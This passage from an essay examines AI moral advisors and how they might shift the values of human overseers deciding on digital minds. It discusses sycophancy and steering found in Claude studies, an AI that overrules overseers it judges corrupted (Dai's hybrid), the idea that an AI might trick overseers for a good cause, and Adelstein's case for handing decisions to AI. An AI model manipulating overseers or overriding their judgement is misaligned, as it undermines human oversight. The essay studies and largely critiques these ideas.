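| Strong resistance, including refusals | 3.0% | 4.7% |
| No values to respond to | 35.7% | – |

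The assistant reframes a value when it acknowledges the user's concern but redirects it or adds a new perspective. In the prompt's example, a user expresses religious and nationalist pride. The assistant respects the religious and cultural side, deliberately drops the confrontational side, and directs the user's energy towards serving humanity.

Reframing matters for the overseers because they could easily miss it. A user who meets resistance knows there is a disagreement, but a reframed value starts from something the user said and may still feel like their own. Suppose an overseer argues that closing the data centre would be unfair to patients, and the advisor replies that fairness means giving every affected being a hearing. The overseer started with an argument for the patients and now has one for the digital minds, and might sincerely describe it as the same view, better expressed. The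 advisor has helped if the overseer would defend that account of fairness as a reason, but has steered them if they were persuaded only by the word "fairness".

The assistant stated its values openly more often when it reframed or resisted the user's values than when it supported them. This is mildly reassuring, since people can argue with a value they can see. Reframing was most typical of conversations about mental health and relationships, where a user might stress self-improvement and the assistant might reply with emotional validation. Few people would object to much of this. But the transcripts don't show whether the users changed their minds, and the method doesn't record whether the user or the assistant introduced a value.

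The percentages are also rough. Human reviewers agreed with the chosen category in 90% of the 80 conversations they checked, so errors could easily distort a category as small as reframing. The share of conversations in which no user values were identified was 35.7% with the prompt used for the table, which counted both explicit and strongly implied values, and 54.9% with the prompt that counted only explicit ones.

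Support can influence people too, if they take agreement as confirmation. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) examined about 38,000 conversations from March and April 2026 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. An automatic grader found sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement or praise, in 9% of them, including 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Of these subjects, spirituality is the closest to the overseers' question, because no later event is likely to correct a bad answer. But a grader may struggle to distinguish flattery from respect for someone's faith.

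Sycophancy was about twice as common when users pushed back. An overseer who disliked an objection might therefore talk the advisor out of it and conclude that the objection was weak. Developers can apparently reduce sycophancy. Anthropic trained newer models on invented relationship conversations, among other changes, and in a difficult test Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about relationships half as often as its predecessor.

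### When people ask the AI to judge

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations from a week in December 2025, looking for ways AI might disempower its users. One of these is the distortion of value judgements, where a person makes judgements that don't reflect their own values. Anthropic gives the example of someone deciding whether to leave a job. They care most about creative fulfilment, but after talking to Claude they start to give more weight to titles and pay.

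A transcript rarely shows what a person really values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for distortion. They compare this potential to a patient's dependence on a doctor, which creates an opportunity for harm even if the doctor never abuses it. For value judgements, the potential exists when a user delegates moral questions to the AI.

| Potential for distorted value judgements | What the user does | Frequency |
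|---|---|---|
| Mild | Occasionally asks what Claude thinks about values, but keeps the decision | 1 in 70 conversations |
| Moderate | Regularly has Claude decide what is right, for example whether they are a good person | 1 in 210 |
| Severe | Systematically hands moral judgement to Claude | 1 in 2,100 |

Claude also assigned these levels. In a comparison with human ratings, over 95% of Claude's were within one level, but that standard counts mixing up mild and moderate as agreement. Mild cases are so much more common that if Claude mistook one in ten of them for moderate, about a third of the cases in the moderate row would be mistakes.

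Sharma and colleagues examined about 7,900 conversations in the top two levels. Nearly all the users asked for a verdict, with questions such as "am I wrong?", and they rarely pushed back. Claude most often judged somebody's character, such as calling a partner toxic based on one side's account. Anthropic concludes that users mostly gave up their own judgement and Claude went along with it, rather than Claude steering them.

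This measure would suit the overseers badly. They would ask their advisor about values every day, so they would probably reach at least the mild level even if they examined every answer carefully. The measure detects delegation, so it would also miss an advisor that steered people who delegated nothing. If an overseer spent months arguing with an advisor that offered several perspectives and never gave a verdict, those conversations would fall into the lowest category, "none", even if the advisor had settled the outcome by presenting page A before page C.

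Sharma and colleagues found no case in the 1.5 million conversations where a user's value judgements had actually become distorted. They warn against treating this as good news, because their method could find such a case only if the user recognised the harm and mentioned it in the same conversation. They did find users who had adopted false beliefs that Claude endorsed, and most of those users kept believing them.

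### What users' ratings show

Claude's users can rate a conversation with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Sharma and colleagues ran the same analysis on more than 500,000 rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distorted value judgements were more likely to get a thumbs up than the average conversation. This sample did contain some apparent cases of actual distortion, and users rated those well below average.

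The ratings are weak evidence that people like handing over their judgement at first and see the problem later. The researchers recognised actual distortion partly by expressions of regret, and people who regret a conversation will naturally rate it badly. We can therefore learn little from the low ratings about people whose values changed but who never regretted it. People who rate conversations may also be unusual.

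Developers who trained an advisor on such ratings could end up rewarding it for making people's moral judgements for them. Sharma and colleagues tested a more standard scoring model, which Anthropic had trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering answers and used the model to choose the best of up to 32 answers to each. This selection had little effect on the share of disempowering answers, so it didn't correct the problem or produce the amplification that Shapira and colleagues' formula allows.

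### One user's judgement of their own case

The large studies do not track users after a conversation ends. A self-experiment from April 2026, *AI for life strategy advice*, covers only one person but includes what that person thought afterwards. The writer, who has a PhD in philosophy, described their life and five current goals to eight AI tools or set-ups and asked each to suggest improvements to the goals themselves. The writer then scored the answers from −5 to +5 by how well the advice "landed" and whether it seemed to offer real insight.

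Claude Sonnet 4.6, instructed to act as a gifted teacher of wisdom, scored 2. It suggested a new activity based on the writer's inherited rights to their father's books. Two of its six other suggestions were goals the writer hadn't listed. The writer had sketched the goals in about ten minutes, and thought they would probably have included those two if they had spent longer. They called this impressive and said Claude had modestly increased their self-understanding.

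The writer may be right, but they could honestly make the same judgement in at least three situations. They may already have had both goals and forgotten to write them down, they may have been on the way to forming them, or the goals may have come to feel like their own because they had just read a persuasive case for them. To find out which was true, they would have had to spend the extra time *before* asking Claude, and it's too late for that now that they know its answer.

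Even if the judgement were correct, we wouldn't know whether Claude had helped the writer or steered them. Suppose the writer would have added five goals given another hour, but stopped looking because Claude suggested two of them. They would have reached those two anyway, but Claude's selection would still have changed their plans. People can also benefit greatly from something they would never have thought of, as the overseers would if the advisor told them about the line of code that caused the reports of distress.

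The judgement also becomes less reliable with time. Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Memory Gap*, had 184 people think of solutions to practical problems and write a sentence about each, sometimes with a chatbot's help. A week later, they tried to remember which ideas had come from working with the chatbot. When an idea had come from working with the chatbot but the participant had written the sentence alone, the odds of naming the idea's source correctly were 95% lower than when the participant had done both alone. Someone who was right 90% of the time about work done entirely alone would be right about 31% of the time about these ideas. Participants also overestimated their accuracy.

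Those ideas were about problems such as plastic waste in the ocean, and people may remember the origins of their values better. But an overseer who spends a month developing an advisor's suggestion is in much the same position as those participants. A transcript would show who mentioned the idea first, but not whether the overseer would have thought of it alone.

The self-experiment shows more about how advisors differ. Auren, a commercial tool, told the writer that they had too many goals. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played a character, described in a document, who was critical of modern habits of optimisation. It called the goals a defence against grief and recommended six months without setting any. Claude Sonnet 4.6 played the same character but described a pattern of restless exploration, then gently questioned the writer's wish to have an impact through writing. This last conversation scored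 4, the highest of the eight, and its account of the writer's motives still felt important to them weeks later.

The writer scored both Auren and Sonnet 4.5 at −2 for making confident psychological diagnoses from thin evidence. A thoughtful user can evidently notice and reject clumsy influence. But scores based on how well the user receives advice can't distinguish the most accurate account of a person from the most appealing one. The writer also saw all the answers, so one may have affected their reaction to another. Gloor's simulated copies would provide a cleaner test, because each copy would consult one tool without knowing what the others had heard.

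### Comparing conversations with experiments

Both observations and experiments indicate that people's approval is a poor way to detect influence. Users liked the conversations in which they handed over moral judgement. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 53 people, who found a chatbot that was secretly shifting their moral ratings no less likeable than a neutral one. The overseers should therefore put little weight on their own satisfaction with an advisor.

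The low rates of delegation don't contradict the experiments, which measured influence. Wolff's participants made their own decisions after reading the advice, so Sharma and colleagues would probably have put most of them in the lowest category of delegation. Influence could therefore be more common than severe delegation, which was found in one conversation in 2,100.

Unlike the experiments, the studies of real conversations have no comparison groups. Anthropic acknowledges that its transcripts can't show whether Claude changed anyone's mind, or who people would have asked instead of Claude. But only these studies show what people choose to ask. More than three-quarters of the requests for personal guidance were about health, careers, relationships or money. Later events can expose bad advice on most of these subjects, but not bad advice about digital minds.

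Neither kind of evidence follows people through years of reflection with one advisor. Sharma and colleagues had to treat each conversation separately, so they would miss a slight bias that added up over hundreds of conversations. Anthropic suggests interviewing people some time after they receive guidance. The interviews would show what people did and how they feel about it, but if the guidance had changed their values, they would be judging by their new values.

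## Designs meant to leave the conclusion with the overseers

If overseers can't judge from their own satisfaction whether an advisor has changed their values, they could build an advisor with less power to change them. Philosophers have proposed several designs for artificial moral advisors, AI systems meant to improve people's moral thinking. Most of the proposals deal with everyday choices such as whether to eat meat, but the overseers of the data centre could borrow from all of them. Each design removes only some of the ways an advisor can influence people.

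### An advisor that only asks questions

Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage against the authority machines*, contrast deference with what they call learning by inspiration. You defer to a friend if you take their word that it is raining, but you learn by inspiration if they point at the window and you see the rain for yourself. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai want moral advisors to be "inspiration machines", which give people something to think through, rather than "authority machines", which give verdicts.

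One reason for these designs is deskilling, the loss of an ability through lack of practice. Drivers who rely on a navigation app learn their way around more slowly, and people who rely on moral verdicts may likewise become worse at moral reasoning. The overseers need to keep that ability so they can judge the advisor.

Even an unreliable source can inspire useful thinking. In one of the paper's examples, a colleague's running joke that a biologist has got her statistics wrong makes her think back over her draft and realise that she has. An AI whose philosophical competence nobody can confirm might help the overseers in the same way, which would partly get around Dai's argument. But the biologist knew how to check her statistics. The overseers would gain little from suggestions they couldn't assess, and an advisor that thinks better than they do may make many such suggestions.

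The paper favours a Socratic advisor, which asks people what they mean by a word, why they believe something, or whether they have noticed that two of their claims conflict. It makes no recommendations that people could simply follow. It can still disguise an assertion as a question, such as "are you sure you want to delete something that is begging you not to?"

*Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?* (Lang, 2025) doubts that a Socratic AI could be completely open about values, since something has to determine which questions it asks. Suppose the advisor spends a month questioning the claim that only living organisms can suffer, and never questions the claim that a machine that works like a suffering brain suffers too. Each question might be fair, but the overseers would have tested only one of the two views. They might also trust their conclusion more than they would a recommendation,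 because they had worked it out themselves. They could reduce the advisor's influence by requiring it to raise each hard question about both views.

### An advisor that sets out rival positions

An advisor could instead give the overseers the best case for each view. In *Ethical Issues with Artificial Ethics Assistants*, O'Neill, Klincewicz and Kemmer (2022) imagine a diner called Flora who can't decide between beef, chicken, salmon and a vegan dish. An assistant could argue for each diet from values Flora already holds, or play devil's advocate against whichever she prefers.

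This design addresses one of the chapter's main warnings, that people may adopt beliefs without adequate reasons. If Flora orders a dish only because her assistant recommended it, she can't explain her choice and will be no better prepared to choose next time. Asking the assistant for its reasons may not help, because the computation behind its advice may be too complex for anyone to understand. The overseers would have the same problem if they closed the data centre only because an advisor recommended it and then had to explain the decision to patients. An advisor that sets out arguments at least gives them reasons they can examine.

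An advisor that leaves the conclusion to the overseers still has to choose how to present the arguments. O'Neill and colleagues mention order effects and warn that an assistant may narrow the range of options a person considers. Koralus (2025), in *The philosophic turn for AI agents*, describes a dilemma in which people either become overwhelmed by complex decisions or lose autonomy to whoever arranges their choices. An advisor that presented forty positions on digital minds would overwhelm the overseers, but cutting the list to four would make part of the decision for them. Koralus proposes decentralising the search for truth. The overseers could do this on a small scale by having several people and AIs shorten the list separately, then keeping every position that at least one of them selected.

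The Scholarly Kitchen's *When Your AI Knows You Too Well* (2026) advises researchers to keep arguments from leaning towards what the user wants to hear by having one model or conversation develop an argument, another criticise it, and a third check the claims against a fixed list of criteria and the original sources. The checker shouldn't inherit the first conversation's reasoning or preferences, so having one AI do all three jobs in the same chat isn't enough.

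But separate conversations don't make the two sides equally skilled. If an AI learned mostly from texts that deny moral status to software, its case for that view will probably be better written. The overseers could ask human defenders of each view whether they would endorse the AI's version. This would catch a weak or distorted case, but it wouldn't work for a view with no living defenders.

### An advisor fitted to the overseer's own values

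A foreign moral theory would have less influence if each overseer had an advisor that reasoned from that overseer's own values. Lang's version uses interviews, questionnaires and perhaps records of behaviour to build two models of its user, one of the person they are and one of the person they want to be. It then gives whatever answer it predicts will bring them closer to the person they want to be.

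Lang's example is a lapsed vegetarian whose host offers them meat. The advisor reminds them that they want to give up meat, and they reply that this isn't what they want. There are three possible explanations:

- The advisor's models were wrong.
- The person has really changed their mind.
- The person still holds the old value and is making excuses, or doesn't know their own mind.

The advisor has to work out which is true, and Lang calls this difficulty the Anchoring Problem. An advisor can "drop anchor" and hold people to the values they started with, or "chase the horizon" and follow whatever they say they value now.

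These designs face a problem close to Dai's dilemma about whether an AI should be corrigible to the original user or the current one. If an overseer comes to believe that software can suffer, an advisor corrigible to the original overseer might keep them from learning, while one corrigible to the current overseer would accept the new belief even if its own advice had produced it.

Lang rejects both as general policies and proposes "co-reasoning", in which the advisor and the user owe each other reasons. When the user disowns an old value, the advisor asks what changed. It demands a better explanation for a sudden, large and poorly motivated change than for a small one with a clear motive. If the conversation doesn't settle the matter, the advisor keeps its models unchanged for now. The user has to prove only that the new value is really theirs, not that it is right.

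This would probably catch an overseer who reversed their position overnight after one persuasive conversation. It is much less suited to catching the slow selection of messages in the formal model, where each message moved belief slightly and came with a reason. The overseer could also pass every check, because the new value really would be theirs by then.

Lang discusses an advisor's effect on its user's values separately, as the interference problem. He suggests that by default the advisor should influence people cautiously, for example by sticking to formal text and factual claims in neutral wording. He adds that advertisers, politicians, friends and family already influence people's values. That is true of most users, but the overseers entered a shelter partly to escape such pressure.

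In *Dropping Anchor in Rough Seas* (2025), a reply to Lang, Matthieu Queloz focuses on the difference in power between a person and an AI advisor. He argues that a person's memory is no match for an advisor that can say "you felt differently on these 132 prior occasions". In *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors* (2025), Lang answers that overwhelming evidence *should* be hard to resist, and that people would rightly take it seriously if it came from their diary or from thirty friends and relatives.

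Lang is right if the question is what the overseer used to think. But an overseer who denied moral status to software 132 times before seeing the evidence may have good reason to grant it on the 133rd. An advisor that kept citing the earlier denials would be treating consistency as truth, and would also be choosing which occasions to count.

In many subjects, truths fit together so well that people can infer new ones from those they know. In his other objection, Queloz (2025) argues that, to the extent that truths about values don't fit together in this way, it will be harder for language models to make progress on them, and people will have to decide more themselves. An overseer's settled views about animals, patients and promises may not imply any figure for the moral weight of a digital mind. If the advisor supplies one anyway, it "seeks to predict what the agent must decide", in Queloz's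 words, which Lang quotes. Lang agrees that the person has to decide, and thinks co-reasoning allows for this.

Queloz (2025) argues in *On the Fundamental Limitations of AI Moral Advisors* that the same feature of values limits both advisors fitted to a particular person and general ones. If two values have no correct ranking, a general advisor can't report one either. The paper replies to Muriel Leuenberger, who had concluded from Queloz's work that a general advisor might be the safer choice.

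Personal advisors also always reflect some values other than their users'. O'Neill and colleagues point out that developers, companies and standards bodies build their own values into an assistant through many design choices, and doubt that users could ever confirm that it serves the users' values. Lang would have the advisor take in information only from its user, but concedes that it needs built-in assumptions about logic, evidence and how values change. He suggests that developers may need to disclose some of these assumptions. Queloz goes further and wants the public to be able to contest the norms an advisor works by.

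A detailed model of what each overseer values and which arguments persuade them would also be a security risk, because it would greatly help anyone who wanted to manipulate them. O'Neill and colleagues are wary of highly personalised assistants because they consider such data sensitive.

### Several advisors, and a check with separate panels

As in Shulman's plan, overseers could consult several advisors, including some that rely on intuitions about cases and others that rely on general principles. They would then not depend on one method, and a weakness in any one would be easier to notice. But if all the advisors address the same dozen people, the most persuasive one may convince them, and nobody will know what the others would have achieved alone.

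Separate panels would show this. In a hypothetical experiment, forty panels of overseers consider whether digital minds have moral weight, and a lottery assigns ten panels to each of four advisors. At the end, each panel states its credence, or degree of belief, that they do. The panels' average credences are 30%, 45%, 55% and 70% for the four advisors, and the standard deviation among panels with the same advisor is 8 percentage points.

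The overall average is 50%, so the variance between advisors is

((−20)² + (−5)² + 5² + 20²) / 4 = 212.5

and the variance among panels with the same advisor is 8² = 64. The advisor's share of the total is

212.5 / (212.5 + 64) ≈ 77%.

If the advisors made no difference, the share would still average about 8% by chance with forty panels. A share of 77% would mean that a panel's verdict depended mostly on which advisor it drew in the lottery.

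A gap between the panels' verdicts could arise without any advisor steering its panels, because one advisor might have found an excellent argument that the others missed. The panels could then exchange transcripts and vote again. If their verdicts converged, the gap was probably due to arguments that some panels hadn't heard, although a very persuasive transcript could have the same effect. If the gap remained after every panel had read all the transcripts, the overseers should suspect that something other than the arguments was causing it, such as which advisor each panel had met first.

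A low share would be even harder to interpret, as two variations show.

| Case | Average credence for each advisor | Spread within each group | Advisor's share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 30, 45, 55, 70 | 8 points | 77% |
| Advisors share a leaning | 68, 70, 70, 72 | 8 points | 3% |
| Panels disagree widely | 30, 45, 55, 70 | 30 points | 19% |

In the second case, the choice of advisor hardly matters. But panels with no advisor might have averaged 40%, which would mean all four advisors raised the figure by about 30 points. The calculation would miss this because it measures only the differences between advisors. Four AIs that learned from the same texts could easily push panels in the same direction. Adding panels without an advisor would reveal this, but those panels would also lack the advisors' help, so the overseers still wouldn't know whether the advised panels had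 been misled or had learned something.

In the third case, the advisors differ as much as they did originally. Their share is low only because panels with the same advisor disagree so much with each other. The overseers should therefore look at the gap in points as well as the share. An advisor can also influence its panels without changing their average, for example by raising half of them by 20 points and lowering the other half by 20.

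With twelve people on each panel, the check would need 480 overseers. That seems reasonable for a decision about a billion minds, if there is time.

### Delayed or limited advice

The advisor could also be absent for part of the process. O'Neill and colleagues distinguish help given before people consider a moral question from help given while they consider it. An AI might train the overseers in logic, in noticing their own biases and in taking another's point of view, then leave them to consider the data centre on their own. It would not control the wording or order of their arguments. The training could still bias the result. For example, people who had spent a year practising empathy might take reports of distress more seriously than people who had spent it on logic.

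The overseers can also withhold information from the advisor. The Scholarly Kitchen recommends that researchers ask their question before revealing which answer they prefer, then reveal it and ask whether and why the AI's analysis changes. It also recommends putting the same question to a personalised account and to one that knows less about the user. If the advisor's analysis of digital minds becomes more sceptical once it learns that most overseers want to open the centre, they have caught it telling them what they want to hear. These tests are easy to run, but they would miss a bias that doesn't depend on who is asking.

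An even more limited advisor would say nothing about digital minds. O'Neill and colleagues, for example, describe a proposal for a monitor that warns people when stress or lack of sleep may be impairing their moral judgement. Even this monitor could affect the vote without making any argument, if it suggested a break only when the overseers were leaning towards closure. The overseers could prevent this by setting the conditions for a warning in advance.

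Overseers who start without an advisor may spend years on a factual mistake that it could have corrected in a minute, and they may become attached to a verdict before they hear the best objection to it. Delaying the advisor might still waste less time than this suggests. Stefan Torges writes in *How long is the long reflection?* (2026) that AI can speed up learning but "cannot speed up becoming". If part of reflection consists of slowly turning into a different person, the overseers could do that part without an advisor and lose little.

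### Dai's proposal to undo the damage later

All these designs try to prevent bad influence, while Dai proposed a hybrid that would let an AI recover from it. *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety* gives an example of the accidental corruption Dai had in mind, in which an aligned AI gives people so much power so quickly that their moral development can't keep up.

In the hybrid, the AI's final goal refers to what a group of idealised humans would conclude. These humans might be software emulations, as in Christiano's indirect normativity, but here they would live together in a safe, familiar environment. Running the emulations would take too much computing power at first, so the designers give the AI a hint that it can serve its final goal in the meantime by learning from actual humans. If those humans become corrupted, the AI may eventually grow powerful enough to stop relying on them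 and work out directly what the idealised group would want.

In the data centre case, the overseers' vote would then be provisional. If an advisor had led them to give digital minds no weight, the AI might later calculate that the idealised group would give those minds full weight, and reverse the policy. The reversal would not undo the distress they had suffered in the intervening years.

Rohin Shah doubted that people could build an AI able to correct human values in this way. He thought it would be very hard to make an AI safe without relying on humans to determine what good behaviour is, and thousands of years of human effort had produced little agreement on what is good. Dai replied that those years were a tiny fraction of the thinking that the universe's resources would allow. Dai also preferred a white-box route, which didn't require people to define goodness.

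Shah also said he would often trust real people in a situation more than idealised people judging it from afar. His example was the journalist Christopher Hitchens, who considered waterboarding an acceptable way to interrogate prisoners until he underwent it himself. Dai and Christiano answered that idealised people could choose to have any experience they thought would improve their views, once they were ready for it. Shah accepted this and withdrew the objection. However, someone might refuse to be waterboarded even if the experience would improve their judgement.

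Shah hoped instead to train the humans who supervise AI to avoid these weaknesses. Dai raised the familiar objection that power might corrupt the supervisors despite their training, but Shah wasn't sure this ruled out the idea.

Another reader thought that reflection was the danger and that gut instincts were the safeguard, since they stop people from killing for a grand theory. Dai replied that instincts developed in a narrow range of situations. If a computer game accidentally evolves creatures that seem sentient, gut feeling offers little help in deciding whether the player may switch the game off, whether it matters if they save it first, or whether identical creatures in another copy make a difference. The overseers face almost the same questions. Dai later suggested that intuition and deliberate reasoning should check each other.

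Under the hybrid, the AI would obey the overseers until it concluded that they were corrupted, then overrule them, and they would sincerely disagree. An AI with a mistaken model of the idealised group would also overrule them, for what looked like the same reason, and the overseers couldn't tell the difference. If they could veto corrections, corrupted overseers would veto the justified ones too.

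### The case for letting the AI decide

The designs so far assume that the conclusion should remain with the overseers. Matthew Adelstein disagrees in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026). He argues that AIs that reason carefully about ethics, and change their values when they find good arguments, should eventually make most high-stakes decisions. He expects such AIs to be more virtuous and intelligent than people, and quick enough to deal with very rapid change.

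The argument depends on how much value a moral mistake could lose. Adelstein compares a future that follows the correct values, one that follows a compromise between reasonable moral theories, and one that nobody guides by any moral view. He guesses that each is worth less than a tenth as much as the one before it, so an unguided future would lose more than 99% of the possible value. He expects human control to lead to the unguided future, because most people spend little time working out what would do the most good and might ignore an AI that told them.

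On this view, the overseers have more reason to fear error than to fear the AI's influence. If an AI would be right about digital minds nine times in ten and the overseers only six times in ten, every design that weakens the AI's influence makes a catastrophe more likely. If a billion digital minds were suffering, it would matter little to them whether the AI had to trick the overseers into helping.

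Adelstein also answers the complaint that this would disenfranchise humanity, arguing that digital minds could greatly outnumber humans, so a future that denies them a say might disenfranchise far more beings. One of his more promising routes to a handover is to give digital minds political rights. He also suggests a deal in which humans keep the resources near Earth.

He wouldn't hand over power to today's AIs. He would first want strong evidence that AIs aren't scheming. He would also want them to have philosophical skill, stable preferences, enough intelligence for the decisions involved, a willingness to keep revising their values, and a record of doing well in lower-stakes work, such as running a company.

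Requiring the AI to be skilled at philosophy brings back the problem that handing over was supposed to solve. Adelstein suggests surveying philosophers and designing tests, but existing tests can't reliably distinguish a skilled AI with true conclusions from an equally skilled one with false ones. Running a company well would show competence where results are visible, but the doubt is about areas where they aren't. Forethought's companion piece gives perhaps a 60% chance that people could in principle build AIs that find the right answers to important moral questions. Adelstein adds that even AIs that fell short would probably be closer to the truth than humans.

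He may be right about humans as they usually behave, but the overseers would have time, protection and AI help, so the AI should be compared with people in those conditions. Some groups of people have made philosophical progress over the centuries, which is evidence that humans can do it. Nobody has comparable evidence about AIs working on their own.

Influence towards the truth is also welcome only if there is a truth to reach. If there isn't, Adelstein would have the AI act as a parliament of the views that people would hold after ideal reflection. If half of people would end up judging a population by its total welfare, that view would get half the seats. But people could reach different views depending on how they reflect, so the AI would have to choose which way of reflecting determines the seats.

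Adelstein's plan needs good advisors in any case. Before a full handover, he wants a period in which people make high-stakes decisions mostly in consultation with AI. During that period they would have to decide whether to hand over power, and the system advising them might be one that would receive it. The data centre is an example of this conflict of interest. If the overseers concluded that a billion digital minds deserved votes, they would have gone a long way towards handing over the decisions as well.

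Overseers who weren't sure about handing moral decisions to AI could make the handover reversible. Forethought's interview with Adelstein covered whether humans should be able to take back control or should "tie ourselves to the mast". A right to take back control would protect people only as long as they could judge when to use it, and they might lose that ability after leaving moral decisions to AI for generations. But if people bound themselves permanently, they could never correct an AI that was wrong from the start.
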